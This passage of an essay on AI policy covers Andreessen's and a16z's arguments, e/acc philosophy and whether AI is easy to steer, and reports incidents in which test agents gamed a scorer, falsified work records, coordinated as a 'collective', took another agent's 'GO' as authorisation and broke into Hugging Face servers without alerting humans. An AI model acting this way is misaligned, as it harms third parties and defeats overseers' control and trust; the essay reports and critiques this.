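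Andreessen is less specific about cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists, which he mentions in a single sentence. He argues that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in bad hands also make it powerful in good ones, and concludes that there is "no question" a world full of AI would be much safer than today's. But if both attackers and defenders are better armed, neither side has a clear advantage. To reach a safer world, he adds the condition that society should put into defence all the effort it now spends on trying to ban AI. That may be good advice, but his prediction assumes that people will take it and that it will work.

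Andreessen's closing plan, as The Decoder summarises it, would let open-source AI spread freely and let both large companies and startups build AI aggressively without government interference, though the large companies should not be allowed to form a cartel. Governments and companies should work together to manage the risks and to use AI on global problems, and the final aim is Western dominance. The plan gives the state a role in defence and in the contest with China, so it isn't purely libertarian, but it relies entirely on governments and companies working together to deal with misuse.

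### The manifesto and the cost of delay

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed four months later. Andreessen wrote it as a creed, with dozens of sentences that begin "We believe". He argues that everything good depends on economic growth, and that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He considers AI the best technology yet because it can help solve nearly any problem, including many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics.

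From this he concludes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and, most notoriously, that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, are "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* applies this claim to any impediment to AI. He wrote about deceleration, which is narrower, since a rule on labelling AI products might not slow AI. But he would surely think that most of the rules governments have proposed for AI models would slow it.

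The argument behind the word "murder" is a serious one. If a treatment would save ten thousand people a year and a rule delays it by a year, ten thousand people die, and hardly anyone blames the rule. Regulators usually get far more criticism for approving something harmful than for delaying something good, so they probably tend to move too slowly.

But the sum leaves out the deaths that a faster or freer release would cause. Andreessen can't think this number is zero, because he had accepted four months earlier that AI would help terrorists. The argument also has little bearing on open weights in particular. A rule against publishing the weights of one model that is unusually good at designing viruses need not delay a tool that reads X-rays, and a hospital could still use the dangerous model's other abilities through its developer. Andreessen might reply that real rules aren't this precise,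 and often they aren't, but that would be a reason to argue about how to write a particular rule.

Andreessen says almost nothing about misuse in the manifesto. The closest he comes is saying that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. His examples include electric light for darkness, the Green Revolution for starvation and vaccines for pandemics. But even if people can eventually solve every such problem, a great many can die first, as in a pandemic before a vaccine is available.

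The manifesto also makes misuse harder to raise as a concern. Andreessen lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. He objects most to the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold a technology back until they know it is safe. He thinks it stopped the West from building nuclear power stations, which he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. This is a good example of caution doing harm, but someone can support nuclear power stations and still oppose the sale of plutonium in shops, and his argument about delay would apply only to the power stations.

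Andreessen is as confident about human control in the manifesto as in the earlier essay. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine", meaning technology and markets feeding each other, from the accelerationist writer Nick Land, and insists that it works for people. He hasn't withdrawn any of the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 the firm reissued a podcast about it, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

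### The firm's later line: regulate use, not development

Andreessen's firm has since taken a more lawyerly position. In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 that September. In December, *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) proposed as a general test that governments should make new rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risk.

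Casado uses "marginal risk" in an unusual sense, to mean a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms once did. But a model could add a great deal of harm without creating a new class of it, for example by letting ten times as many people run convincing frauds. Casado's definition might then justify no new rules. He also pointed to false alarms. Some people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect, and the fake videos that many expected to sway the 2024 election had not done so. That was decent evidence in December 2024, but he was writing before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and a good record with older models becomes weaker evidence about new ones as they improve.

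Perault (2025) supplied the slogan a month later in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He argues that the law should punish people who do harm with AI and leave the building of models alone. When someone attacks a person with a hammer, he writes, prosecutors charge the attacker and lawmakers don't regulate how hammers are made. He adds that nobody licensed the protocols behind websites and email. He also argues that rules on development would protect the companies that are already ahead, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and startups can't. He would rather spend money training prosecutors to handle crimes that involve AI.

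The hammer analogy assumes that a capable model is more like a hammer than like a car, a medicine or an explosive, which is the point in dispute. A man with a hammer can hurt a few people and is usually still nearby when the police arrive. Governments regulate how companies make cars, medicines and explosives because punishing someone after a disaster isn't a good enough remedy. The argument about startups is stronger, although a law could address much of it by exempting small companies or weak models.

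The slogan also affects open and closed models differently. If a policy relies on catching users, police have the hardest job with open-weight models, where they can expect the least help from the developer.

In September 2025 Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, repeated the slogan and added a call to keep open source open. By January 2026 a16z had turned its views into nine proposals for Congress in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which differs sharply from the 2023 essays. The firm wants companies to bar children under thirteen unless a parent consents, and to publish basic facts about their models, such as who built them and what they are for. It wants Congress to take the lead on model development and the states to police harmful uses within their borders. It also suggests that a federal office might test models for their ability to help with chemical,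 biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, or to "evade human control".

In 2023 Andreessen called the idea that AI might turn on people a "superstitious handwave". Perhaps the firm has changed its mind, or perhaps it expects the tests to find nothing. The office it suggests would only measure, and the firm does not propose stopping a release over a bad result.

The roadmap also contains the firm's clearest statement about attackers and defenders. The firm accepts that AI allows people with minimal skill to carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure that only the best-equipped states and criminal groups carry out today. But it concludes that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk", because AI strengthens attackers and defenders alike.

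This is Andreessen's argument from symmetry again, and it has the same gap. If a few dozen groups can attack a power grid now and thousands can after AI spreads, the grid's operators have to improve enough to offset the increase. They might manage it, but the fact that attackers and defenders both gain from AI doesn't show that they gain equally.

The firm does say more than Andreessen did about how to help defenders. It wants an antitrust exemption so that AI companies can warn one another about misuse, looser rules for banks that want to adopt AI defences, and government purchases of the best defensive tools. These are sensible ideas, but the first works mainly for closed models, because companies can report only what they see their own users doing.

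The firm discussed its slogan further in the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. The speakers argue that uncertainty about regulation already discourages companies from releasing open models and pushes American researchers towards Chinese ones. They also argue that "AI" has no single definition, so any law about building it will be full of loopholes, and that lawmakers can't know what to regulate until the risks have emerged. The point about definitions is a good one, since a law based on a technical feature of today's models could look silly in a few years. Waiting for risks to emerge is fine for harms that start small, but it means accepting the first occurrence of a harm even if that could be enormous.

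Andreessen's firm now has considerable power to put these views into practice. According to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of Andreessen, he sits on the president's science and technology council, and the firm and its founders have given over $115 million in the current American election cycle. The profile also cites a Bloomberg report from February that White House officials call the firm before they do anything on AI, and that a former official credited its chief lobbyist with an effective veto, which the White House denies. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a hostile account from a watchdog group, adds that the firm successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Andreessen asks who profits from a policy, and his own firm invests in AI companies that would gain from lighter rules. His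 arguments still have to be considered on their merits, as he says of his opponents' arguments.

In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Horowitz opposes the growing push in Washington and elsewhere to restrict open models. By July 2026, when the discussion took place, he was defending open source as critical for security as well as for competition and innovation.

### The physics in the e/acc notes

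Effective accelerationism began as a handful of anonymous accounts on Twitter. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on machine learning at a large technology company, wrote as Beff Jezos, and another founder wrote as Bayeslord. In notes from July 2022, Verdon tries to derive a political programme from thermodynamics.

He begins with a theory by the physicist Jeremy England. Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the energy in sunlight or petrol. When a car burns petrol, the energy ends up in slightly warmer air, where it is no longer useful, and entropy increases. By a theorem about small systems, the probability of such a process divided by the probability of its exact reverse is e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat it gives off, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. So the more heat a change releases, the less likely it is to run backwards.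 England suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy can therefore get stuck, step by step, in arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy, which he called dissipative adaptation.

Beff thinks this produced life, and then nearly everything else. Living things capture free energy and copy themselves, and intelligence helps them find more energy. He regards companies and states as larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation. He concludes that the universe favours futures in which ever larger and smarter civilisations consume ever more energy, and that people should help bring such futures about.

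The conclusion goes far beyond the theorem, which compares a process with its own reverse. The theorem doesn't rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, and which future comes about also depends on other things, including how easily matter can reach it. High energy use isn't unique to intelligence either. A forest fire feeds itself, spreads, and turns free energy into heat much faster than the trees did. Beff could answer that fires burn out, while a civilisation can keep finding new fuel and eventually leave the planet to look for it. Perhaps it can, but England's theory doesn't guarantee it.

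### Variance against control

The second half of the notes is more useful and depends little on the physics. Beff argues that free competition beats control from the top, relying on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In Beff's version, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, meaning how much fitness differs among its members.

Suppose, for example, that half of an economy consists of firms that double in size every year, and the other half of firms that never grow. The economy grows by 50 per cent in the first year. The fast firms then make up two thirds of it, so it grows by 67 per cent in the second year, and by 80 per cent in the third as their share rises further. If every firm had grown by 50 per cent a year, the rate would have stayed at 50 per cent. Growth speeds up only because the firms differ. On Beff's view, regulation makes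 everybody more alike and so slows the process.

He has several reasons for thinking that planners can't do better. They know only part of the situation, and their information gets worse as it passes up the hierarchy. They predict a rule's direct effect and perhaps one further consequence, when it can have thousands. Even total surveillance wouldn't help, because they would still have to simplify everything enough for a human to understand. And if the person at the top is corrupt, nothing below corrects him. Andreessen takes a similar argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and it has a lot of history behind it.

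The argument works as a warning to regulators, who should expect a ban on open weights to have effects they didn't foresee. It is weaker as an argument against all restriction, partly because "fitness" in the theorem means only growth. The theorem gives the same result if the firms that double every year are selling heroin.

The second is that selection needs many trials, and the failures must not destroy the others. When a restaurant fails, the one next door stays open. If one experiment could kill a large part of the population, allowing it adds no useful variety, and very little is lost by preventing it. Beff doesn't discuss this case. He likes the idea of an "archipelago" of small states that try different rules and compete for members. By that reasoning, a country that restricts open weights is one more experiment, and he should object only to a worldwide ban. But a model released in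 one state can be running in all the others the same day, so the states could not really run separate experiments.

### An argument that can do without human safety

Neither half of the notes requires AI to be harmless. Andreessen promises that AI will make people's lives better, so he has to deny that it will turn on them, whereas Beff promises that intelligence will grow. Beff writes that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life, unlike transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings. He counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists", who think intelligence must move to some other material to spread to the stars.

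If AI systems slowly displaced people and went on to build a larger civilisation that used more energy, this would be a success by the measure in the notes. Alignment with human aims could even hinder this outcome, because it would limit the new intelligence to what one species happens to want.

Beff's replies to people who fear AI show this. He says that higher forms of intelligence will win out because they are better at finding resources, and that nobody need worry about "zombies", systems that are intelligent but feel nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them. He also points out that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its evolutionary offshoots. These replies are meant to reassure readers that something worthwhile will exist in the future, but they give no assurance about the readers themselves or their children, who are in the position of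 the earlier species.

This doesn't mean Beff wants people to die out. He writes mostly about growth and space travel, and he could easily believe that humans would do well in the process. But his argument doesn't depend on that, so evidence that AI is dangerous to people wouldn't change his conclusion, though it would badly weaken Andreessen's.

### Is what the universe favours good?

One reader objected in the comments under the notes that something isn't good just because it tends to happen or is bound to happen. In the reader's example, your mother has cancer, and her doctor declines to treat it because he believes the universe wants her nutrients to return to the soil. You would want another doctor even if everything he said about the nitrogen cycle were correct.

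Beff invites the objection by writing that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". It is also odd for e/acc to offer help, because if physics makes the growth of intelligence inevitable, it doesn't need volunteers and regulators can't stop it. If regulators can stop it, people need a reason to prefer it other than the claim that the universe does.

A defender of the notes could give one of three better reasons. The first is that growth has been good for people, which is Andreessen's reason and probably the one that motivates most of e/acc's followers. This is a respectable argument, but it makes human welfare the test, so it matters again whether AI is safe for humans.

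Or he could say that consciousness is valuable wherever it occurs, so a galaxy full of thinking machines would be wonderful even if no human lived to see it. Some thoughtful people hold views like this. But the argument then depends heavily on whether the machines would be conscious, and Beff only assumes that consciousness appears once intelligence is large enough. If he is wrong, his programme might replace people with machines that feel nothing. Someone who accepts the moral view could still want to go slowly until it is known whether the machines would be conscious.

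The third way is to argue that societies that hold back will lose to societies that don't. That may be true, and it would be a reason to fear one's rivals, but it wouldn't make the outcome good. Rivals who believed it could also have reason to agree on limits.

### What e/acc's founders have said since

The founders have denied that they are indifferent to human beings. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024) reports that Beff and Bayeslord had repeatedly said they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, but objected to letting fear guide technology. Bayeslord complained about people who claimed otherwise, and wrote that "we think reliability engineering is valuable work".

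This is much closer to ordinary opinion than the notes are, and the notes don't explain it. One possible reason is that a reliable AI is more useful and so speeds up growth, which would make safety worth having as long as it doesn't slow anything down. Another is that the founders have ordinary human sympathies and treat the physics more as inspiration than as a premise. Asparouhova's account seems to support the second. Beff said in interviews and on Twitter that the original announcement was partly a joke, that e/acc was a "meta philosophy", and that he had wanted an ideology in which engineers were heroes. Many people who put "e/acc" after their names had probably never thought about dissipative adaptation.

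Verdon, whose identity *Forbes* revealed in December 2023, now runs a company called Extropic and argues under his own name. In a 2026 episode, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, he debated Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who also wants acceleration but would steer it away from concentrated power and loss of control. Their subjects included open-source models, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines. The firm reposted the debate in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), describing its theme as how openness and decentralisation affect who benefits from powerful systems.

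In this disagreement, Verdon holds that technological progress, if many people pursue it in competition, spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it, according to a summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. This adds to the notes of 2022, which dealt with how fast civilisation grows and hardly at all with how people might protect themselves from one another. It is also a much more direct argument for open weights, because no company or government can take away a model on someone's own computer.

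Competition may not spread power. Anyone can copy a published model, but few organisations can afford the computers that train the best ones. The leading laboratories are also gathering more computing power and data and restricting access to them, according to the same summary, and nobody forced them to do so. If large computers keep giving large advantages, unregulated competition could itself concentrate power, and Verdon's argument would then depend on cheaper and more open hardware arriving in time.

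Later e/acc therefore does rely on a particular kind of defence. Verdon argues, like Zuckerberg, that many strong actors will keep any one of them from dominating the rest. This is a plausible defence against a tyrant or a monopolist, who has to keep controlling people after winning. It helps less against a group that only wants to do damage, because the group also becomes more powerful and doesn't need to dominate anyone. In the 2022 notes, Beff could have dismissed such a disaster as a failed experiment in a very long process. Verdon can't do so if he wants decentralised AI to keep people safe from domination, and he then needs to explain how people would stop such a group.

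## Do capable AI systems lack goals of their own?

Andreessen's case depends on AI having no goals. Many people who share his optimism defend a different claim, that AI has whatever goals people give it and is easy to steer. The two claims can't both be right, since an AI that reliably takes on the goals people give it does have goals. They are easily confused because either would show that AI does not act against the people who run it.

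If a system works stubbornly at a task and finds a way round every obstacle, that counts against the claim that capable AI systems lack goals of their own. But if its owner set the task and is happy with the methods, the same behaviour also supports the claim that such systems are easy to steer. An opponent of regulation could therefore give up the first claim and lose very little, provided that steering really is easy.

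### Goals without life

A chess program pursues a goal without being alive. At each turn, a traditional program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on for many moves. It scores the positions at the end of these sequences, partly by counting pieces, and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. This search is all the program does, but an opponent does well to assume that it is trying to win, because if they block one route to checkmate, it will look for another.

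The chess program also protects its king, because losing the king means losing the game. It does this without fearing death or having ancestors who survived by being careful. Andreessen overlooks this in his argument about evolution. A machine can act to preserve something, including itself, because doing so helps with its task. A toaster doesn't do this, and it burns the bread if the bread gets stuck.

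Andreessen could reply that the program doesn't want to win. If he means that it feels nothing, he is surely right, but that makes no difference to its opponent. A better reply is that the goal belongs to the programmer, who wrote the scoring rule and could change it. The program is also safe because it can only make legal moves, regardless of whether it has goals.

A trained system's goal is harder to trace to anyone. In reinforcement learning, the developer awards points for good results and adjusts the system so that whatever earned the points becomes more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an example from about a decade earlier, an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, which seemed a reasonable substitute for rewarding good racing. The agent learned to keep hitting the same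 targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race.

Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent went in circles because that earned points, not because its developers intended it or because it was rebelling against them. It may not have had a goal at all, since it could have just learned to turn left at a certain place. One test would be to move the targets and see whether the agent went looking for them, which would show that it was pursuing something, or kept circling the empty water out of habit.

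An AI could have "goals of its own" in two senses. Andreessen argues that AI lacks goals that arise from inside the machine, as hunger does in an animal. But a system can also pursue an aim that no person chose, because training rewarded something slightly different from what the developer wanted. Such an aim is enough to set an AI against the people who run it.

### The case that steering is easy

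In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known case that AI is easy to steer. They compare controlling an AI with controlling a person. Parents, employers and the police can't see what a person is thinking and have to work from outside, using words, wages and punishments. A developer can read and change every number in a model. Training makes these changes automatically, so the developer needn't know which numbers were responsible for a bad answer. The developer can also test the model in thousands of invented situations, which no employer can do with a new employee.

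Pope and Belrose add that human values can't be very complicated, because children learn most of them within a few years. They conclude that a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing should understand those values well before it becomes dangerous. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, according to a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

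An obvious objection is that users regularly get round models' refusals with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks. Belrose and Pope answer that a jailbreak is still a case of a person controlling an AI, though not the person the developer intended. This is a good answer to somebody who fears an AI escaping human control, but it would not reassure somebody who fears that people will use AI for fraud.

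Critics have mostly attacked the idea that developers can see inside their models. One reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, points to a "huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding them, and to the slow progress of research on reading them. It adds that this understanding might come too late to help with the systems that most need it. Belrose and Pope can fairly say that training works whether or not anyone understands the weights, but training strengthens whatever earns the reward, including behaviour that the developer would have objected to if they had noticed it.

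Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues separately that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He thinks people confuse the two because they belong to a social species in which rank has always mattered. Orangutans are clever, live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling one another, and the cleverest humans don't usually run for office. LeCun is very probably right, and his argument answers the fear that a machine will spontaneously develop a desire to rule. It doesn't cover a machine that takes control of things because they are useful for its task, as a chess program takes control of the centre of the board.

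The best recent evidence that AI models are easy to steer is in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026. Anthropic had its model Claude research ten known faults in AI models, including deceiving users, flattering them, and complying with jailbreaks. Claude had to devise training methods to remove the faults, then test and improve those methods. It succeeded with all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models more than four times larger than the ones it had practised on.

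For deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The result with larger models may matter even more, because people often worry that a method that works on a small model will fail on a bigger one. If AI can do this sort of work well, steering could get easier as AI improves, though many people fear the opposite. But each of the ten faults already had a name and a test that measured it, so the study is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to look for.

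### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The instructions made clear that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI ran each agent on an isolated virtual computer without internet access and intended the agents to work separately. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

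Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

The fullest account comes from three outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some of which ran for days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and did not intend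 to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking turned off.

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, warned each other about experiments that had gone wrong, and took assignments from a few agents that acted as coordinators.

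Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But some agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they had got the flag. Most of what followed was an attempt to fool that check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

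Some of them thought Hugging Face, which hosts data as well as models, might hold useful information about the test. On 11 July agents broke into its servers, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers, took credentials for several internal systems, copied some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. Early the next day a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July.

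OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It first noticed something wrong on 19 July, when the agents were breaking into its own research systems and gaining administrator access to a cluster of machines. It connected this with Hugging Face on the 20th and told the public on the 21st.

There had been earlier signs. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and an internal team saw some of this late that month. In June an alert led staff to a run of the same test, and they decided they did not need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared system, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests.

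### A Chinese model in the defence

Hugging Face had already made the attack public on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had run the whole operation. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Its AI-assisted monitoring had spotted the intrusion, and the company then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

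Hugging Face tried using leading commercial models to analyze the log, but their safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. So Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open-source AI* (2026) identifies the maker as the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company's systems.

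This is one of the best practical examples in favour of open weights. A defender needed a capable model at once, and the closed ones refused to help. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

A closed developer can also lift its filters for somebody it trusts. OpenAI's filters got in the way of Wijk and colleagues as well, and OpenAI turned them off so that the investigation could continue. But the investigators were in OpenAI's offices. A company attacked at the weekend may have nobody to ask, so it would need to have arranged this beforehand.

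### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating. OpenAI had said the models were not acting with malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation supports OpenAI's statement, and nobody has found signs that the agents wished Hugging Face any harm.

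The evidence doesn't support the idea that the agents were unaware. Models of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, and the investigators had about 1,300 of these records. In a sample they searched, agents often noted that their actions were unintended. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

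The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60 per cent, the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, and for about 30 per cent it was to find solutions or records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for answers, but by either account they were trying to cheat in a test.

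These numbers are rough. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They say it often judged the agents too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

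Some of the findings are hard to explain as test-taking. Agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own chances but might help the others, and agents that hesitated came under pressure to go ahead. In their reasoning, they called the group "the collective". No one had asked them to serve the group, and the test was supposed to keep them apart.

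There is a fairly ordinary explanation for this. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when several of them worked on one task, and it believes that the habit spread to agents with different tasks. Many of the volunteers also thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But the aim was still real, because the agents ended up working for something that neither their instructions nor their developers had asked for, and this did some harm to their assigned task.

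They were also easy to steer, though not by the people in charge. One agent recognised that it had no permission to harm real systems outside the test, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. This is awkward for the easy-steering claim, because an obedient system is only safe if it can tell whose instructions to follow. Anthropic has separately found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

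Some agents looked at the board, wrote that the activity was unethical and left. One agent vetoed another's proposal to email a researcher asking for access to data because it considered this social engineering, although both were using a system that agents had hacked. But none of them tried to alert a human. The investigators searched all the records and found at most six cases in which an agent had considered it.

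The findings on deception are more reassuring. Many agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own work, and at least 96 did so on a small scale. The intended target was nearly always the automatic scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide things from people, though they say their searches could have missed stronger examples.

### Was this an accident of one test?

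OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier caused by a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. People who argue that models are easy to steer can add that OpenAI was testing hacking with the protections off. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems it shouldn't. The rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software that customers get, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. OpenAI also says the monitoring system it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though by then it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring.

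That is substantial evidence that developers can steer these models when they take the trouble. OpenAI's customers already had the instructions and software that made the difference, but OpenAI hadn't applied them to this test. On this reading, the attack happened because OpenAI was careless, and the obvious remedy is to be more careful.

The behaviour began before the hacking test. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get round the block on internet access. Four days later another agent, stuck on a task that needed a protein database, left a note asking other agents for the file. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour, which made it more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the records of training that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common as training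 went on.

Belrose and Pope are right that training is a powerful way of shaping what a model does. In this case it shaped the model in a direction OpenAI had not chosen, and OpenAI recognised the pattern only after the attack. The behaviour was visible in the records all along, but noticing it required knowing what to look for.

Other companies have had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Software planted by one model ran on 15 systems. One of Meta's models hacked another company during testing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving,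 across all the major AI companies. Most of these were presumably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

In its own assessment of its breaches, Anthropic calls the behaviour misalignment, although a badly configured test makes the breaches look more like honest mistakes. If someone tells an agent to attack a practice target and accidentally leaves it connected to the real world, the agent may do what it was told in the wrong place. Anthropic says it could not find a single root cause and admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty task with no permitted solution, and believes newer training has already reduced part of the problem.

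Anthropic's automated researchers could fix all ten faults in the study, but its auditors missed the fault that led to the breaches. These findings are consistent, because a fault is much easier to fix once somebody has found it. Developers are getting better at steering AI systems, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

OpenAI had a further setback in September, when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was speeding up its training against such behaviour. The tests caught the problem before release, as intended. But a well-funded company with strong reasons to succeed could not make the model dependable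 in time, which is some evidence that steering isn't easy.

### Goals, literal obedience, and whether it matters

A defender of Andreessen might say that none of these systems had goals of its own and that they merely pursued an assigned task too literally. That could be true of an agent that attacks a real company because a badly set-up test presented the company as its target. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because those agents set aside an explicit instruction in order to get a score. An agent that took its instructions literally would have used only the specified flaw and reported failure when that didn't work.

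People still set up the score, so perhaps the goal was borrowed. This resembles the boat race on a larger scale, except that these agents pass the test of moving the targets. When one approach failed, they tried others, for days, and took up new aims, such as gaining access to shared systems that might be useful later. They behaved much more like the chess program than like a toaster. Nothing in the evidence suggests that they felt anything, or that they wanted to survive for its own sake or to rule anyone.

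The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the trouble comes from faulty tasks and careless rewards, developers can fix the tasks, reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible, and keep the monitoring on, as OpenAI now plans to do. An AI that kept the same aim across situations would be a worse problem, particularly if it hid that aim during testing. The evidence from 2026 mostly points to problems that developers can fix, and people who expect a hostile superintelligence shouldn't claim the attack as proof.

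But whether one calls this behaviour a goal, a habit or a misunderstanding makes little difference to the argument against regulation. That argument depends on AI not acting against the people who run it, and OpenAI's agents did act against them for several days. Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers. If Andreessen's claim is a prediction about how AI systems behave, it was wrong about these agents.

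The claim that AI is easy to steer held up better in 2026, if stated modestly. People can steer capable models fairly well when they know which faults to look for and run the model inside the right protections. With a closed model, the developer is responsible for both, and even an expert developer can forget, as OpenAI did. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads it decides what instructions it gets, what tools it can use and whether anyone monitors it. Most people will use it for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets and come to no harm, but the trouble at OpenAI also started with an agent working on a spreadsheet.

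A developer that keeps the weights can also act on what it learns. After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model that had driven it, encrypted the weights and barred its researchers from using them. It could do that because nobody else had a copy. OpenAI doesn't expect this to protect anyone for long, because it predicts that other models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable and that some people will then deliberately use them for such attacks.

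## If a model obeys whoever runs it, what stops a harmful user?

Suppose Belrose and Pope are right, and developers can easily make AI do what people want. A bank could then let an AI agent move its money without worrying that the agent would pursue its own goals. But a gang of fraudsters could rely on its agent too. At present, an agent that misreads its instructions or contacts the wrong victim is a liability to the gang. Better steering lowers the risk of loss of control, but it also makes AI more useful to people who mean harm.

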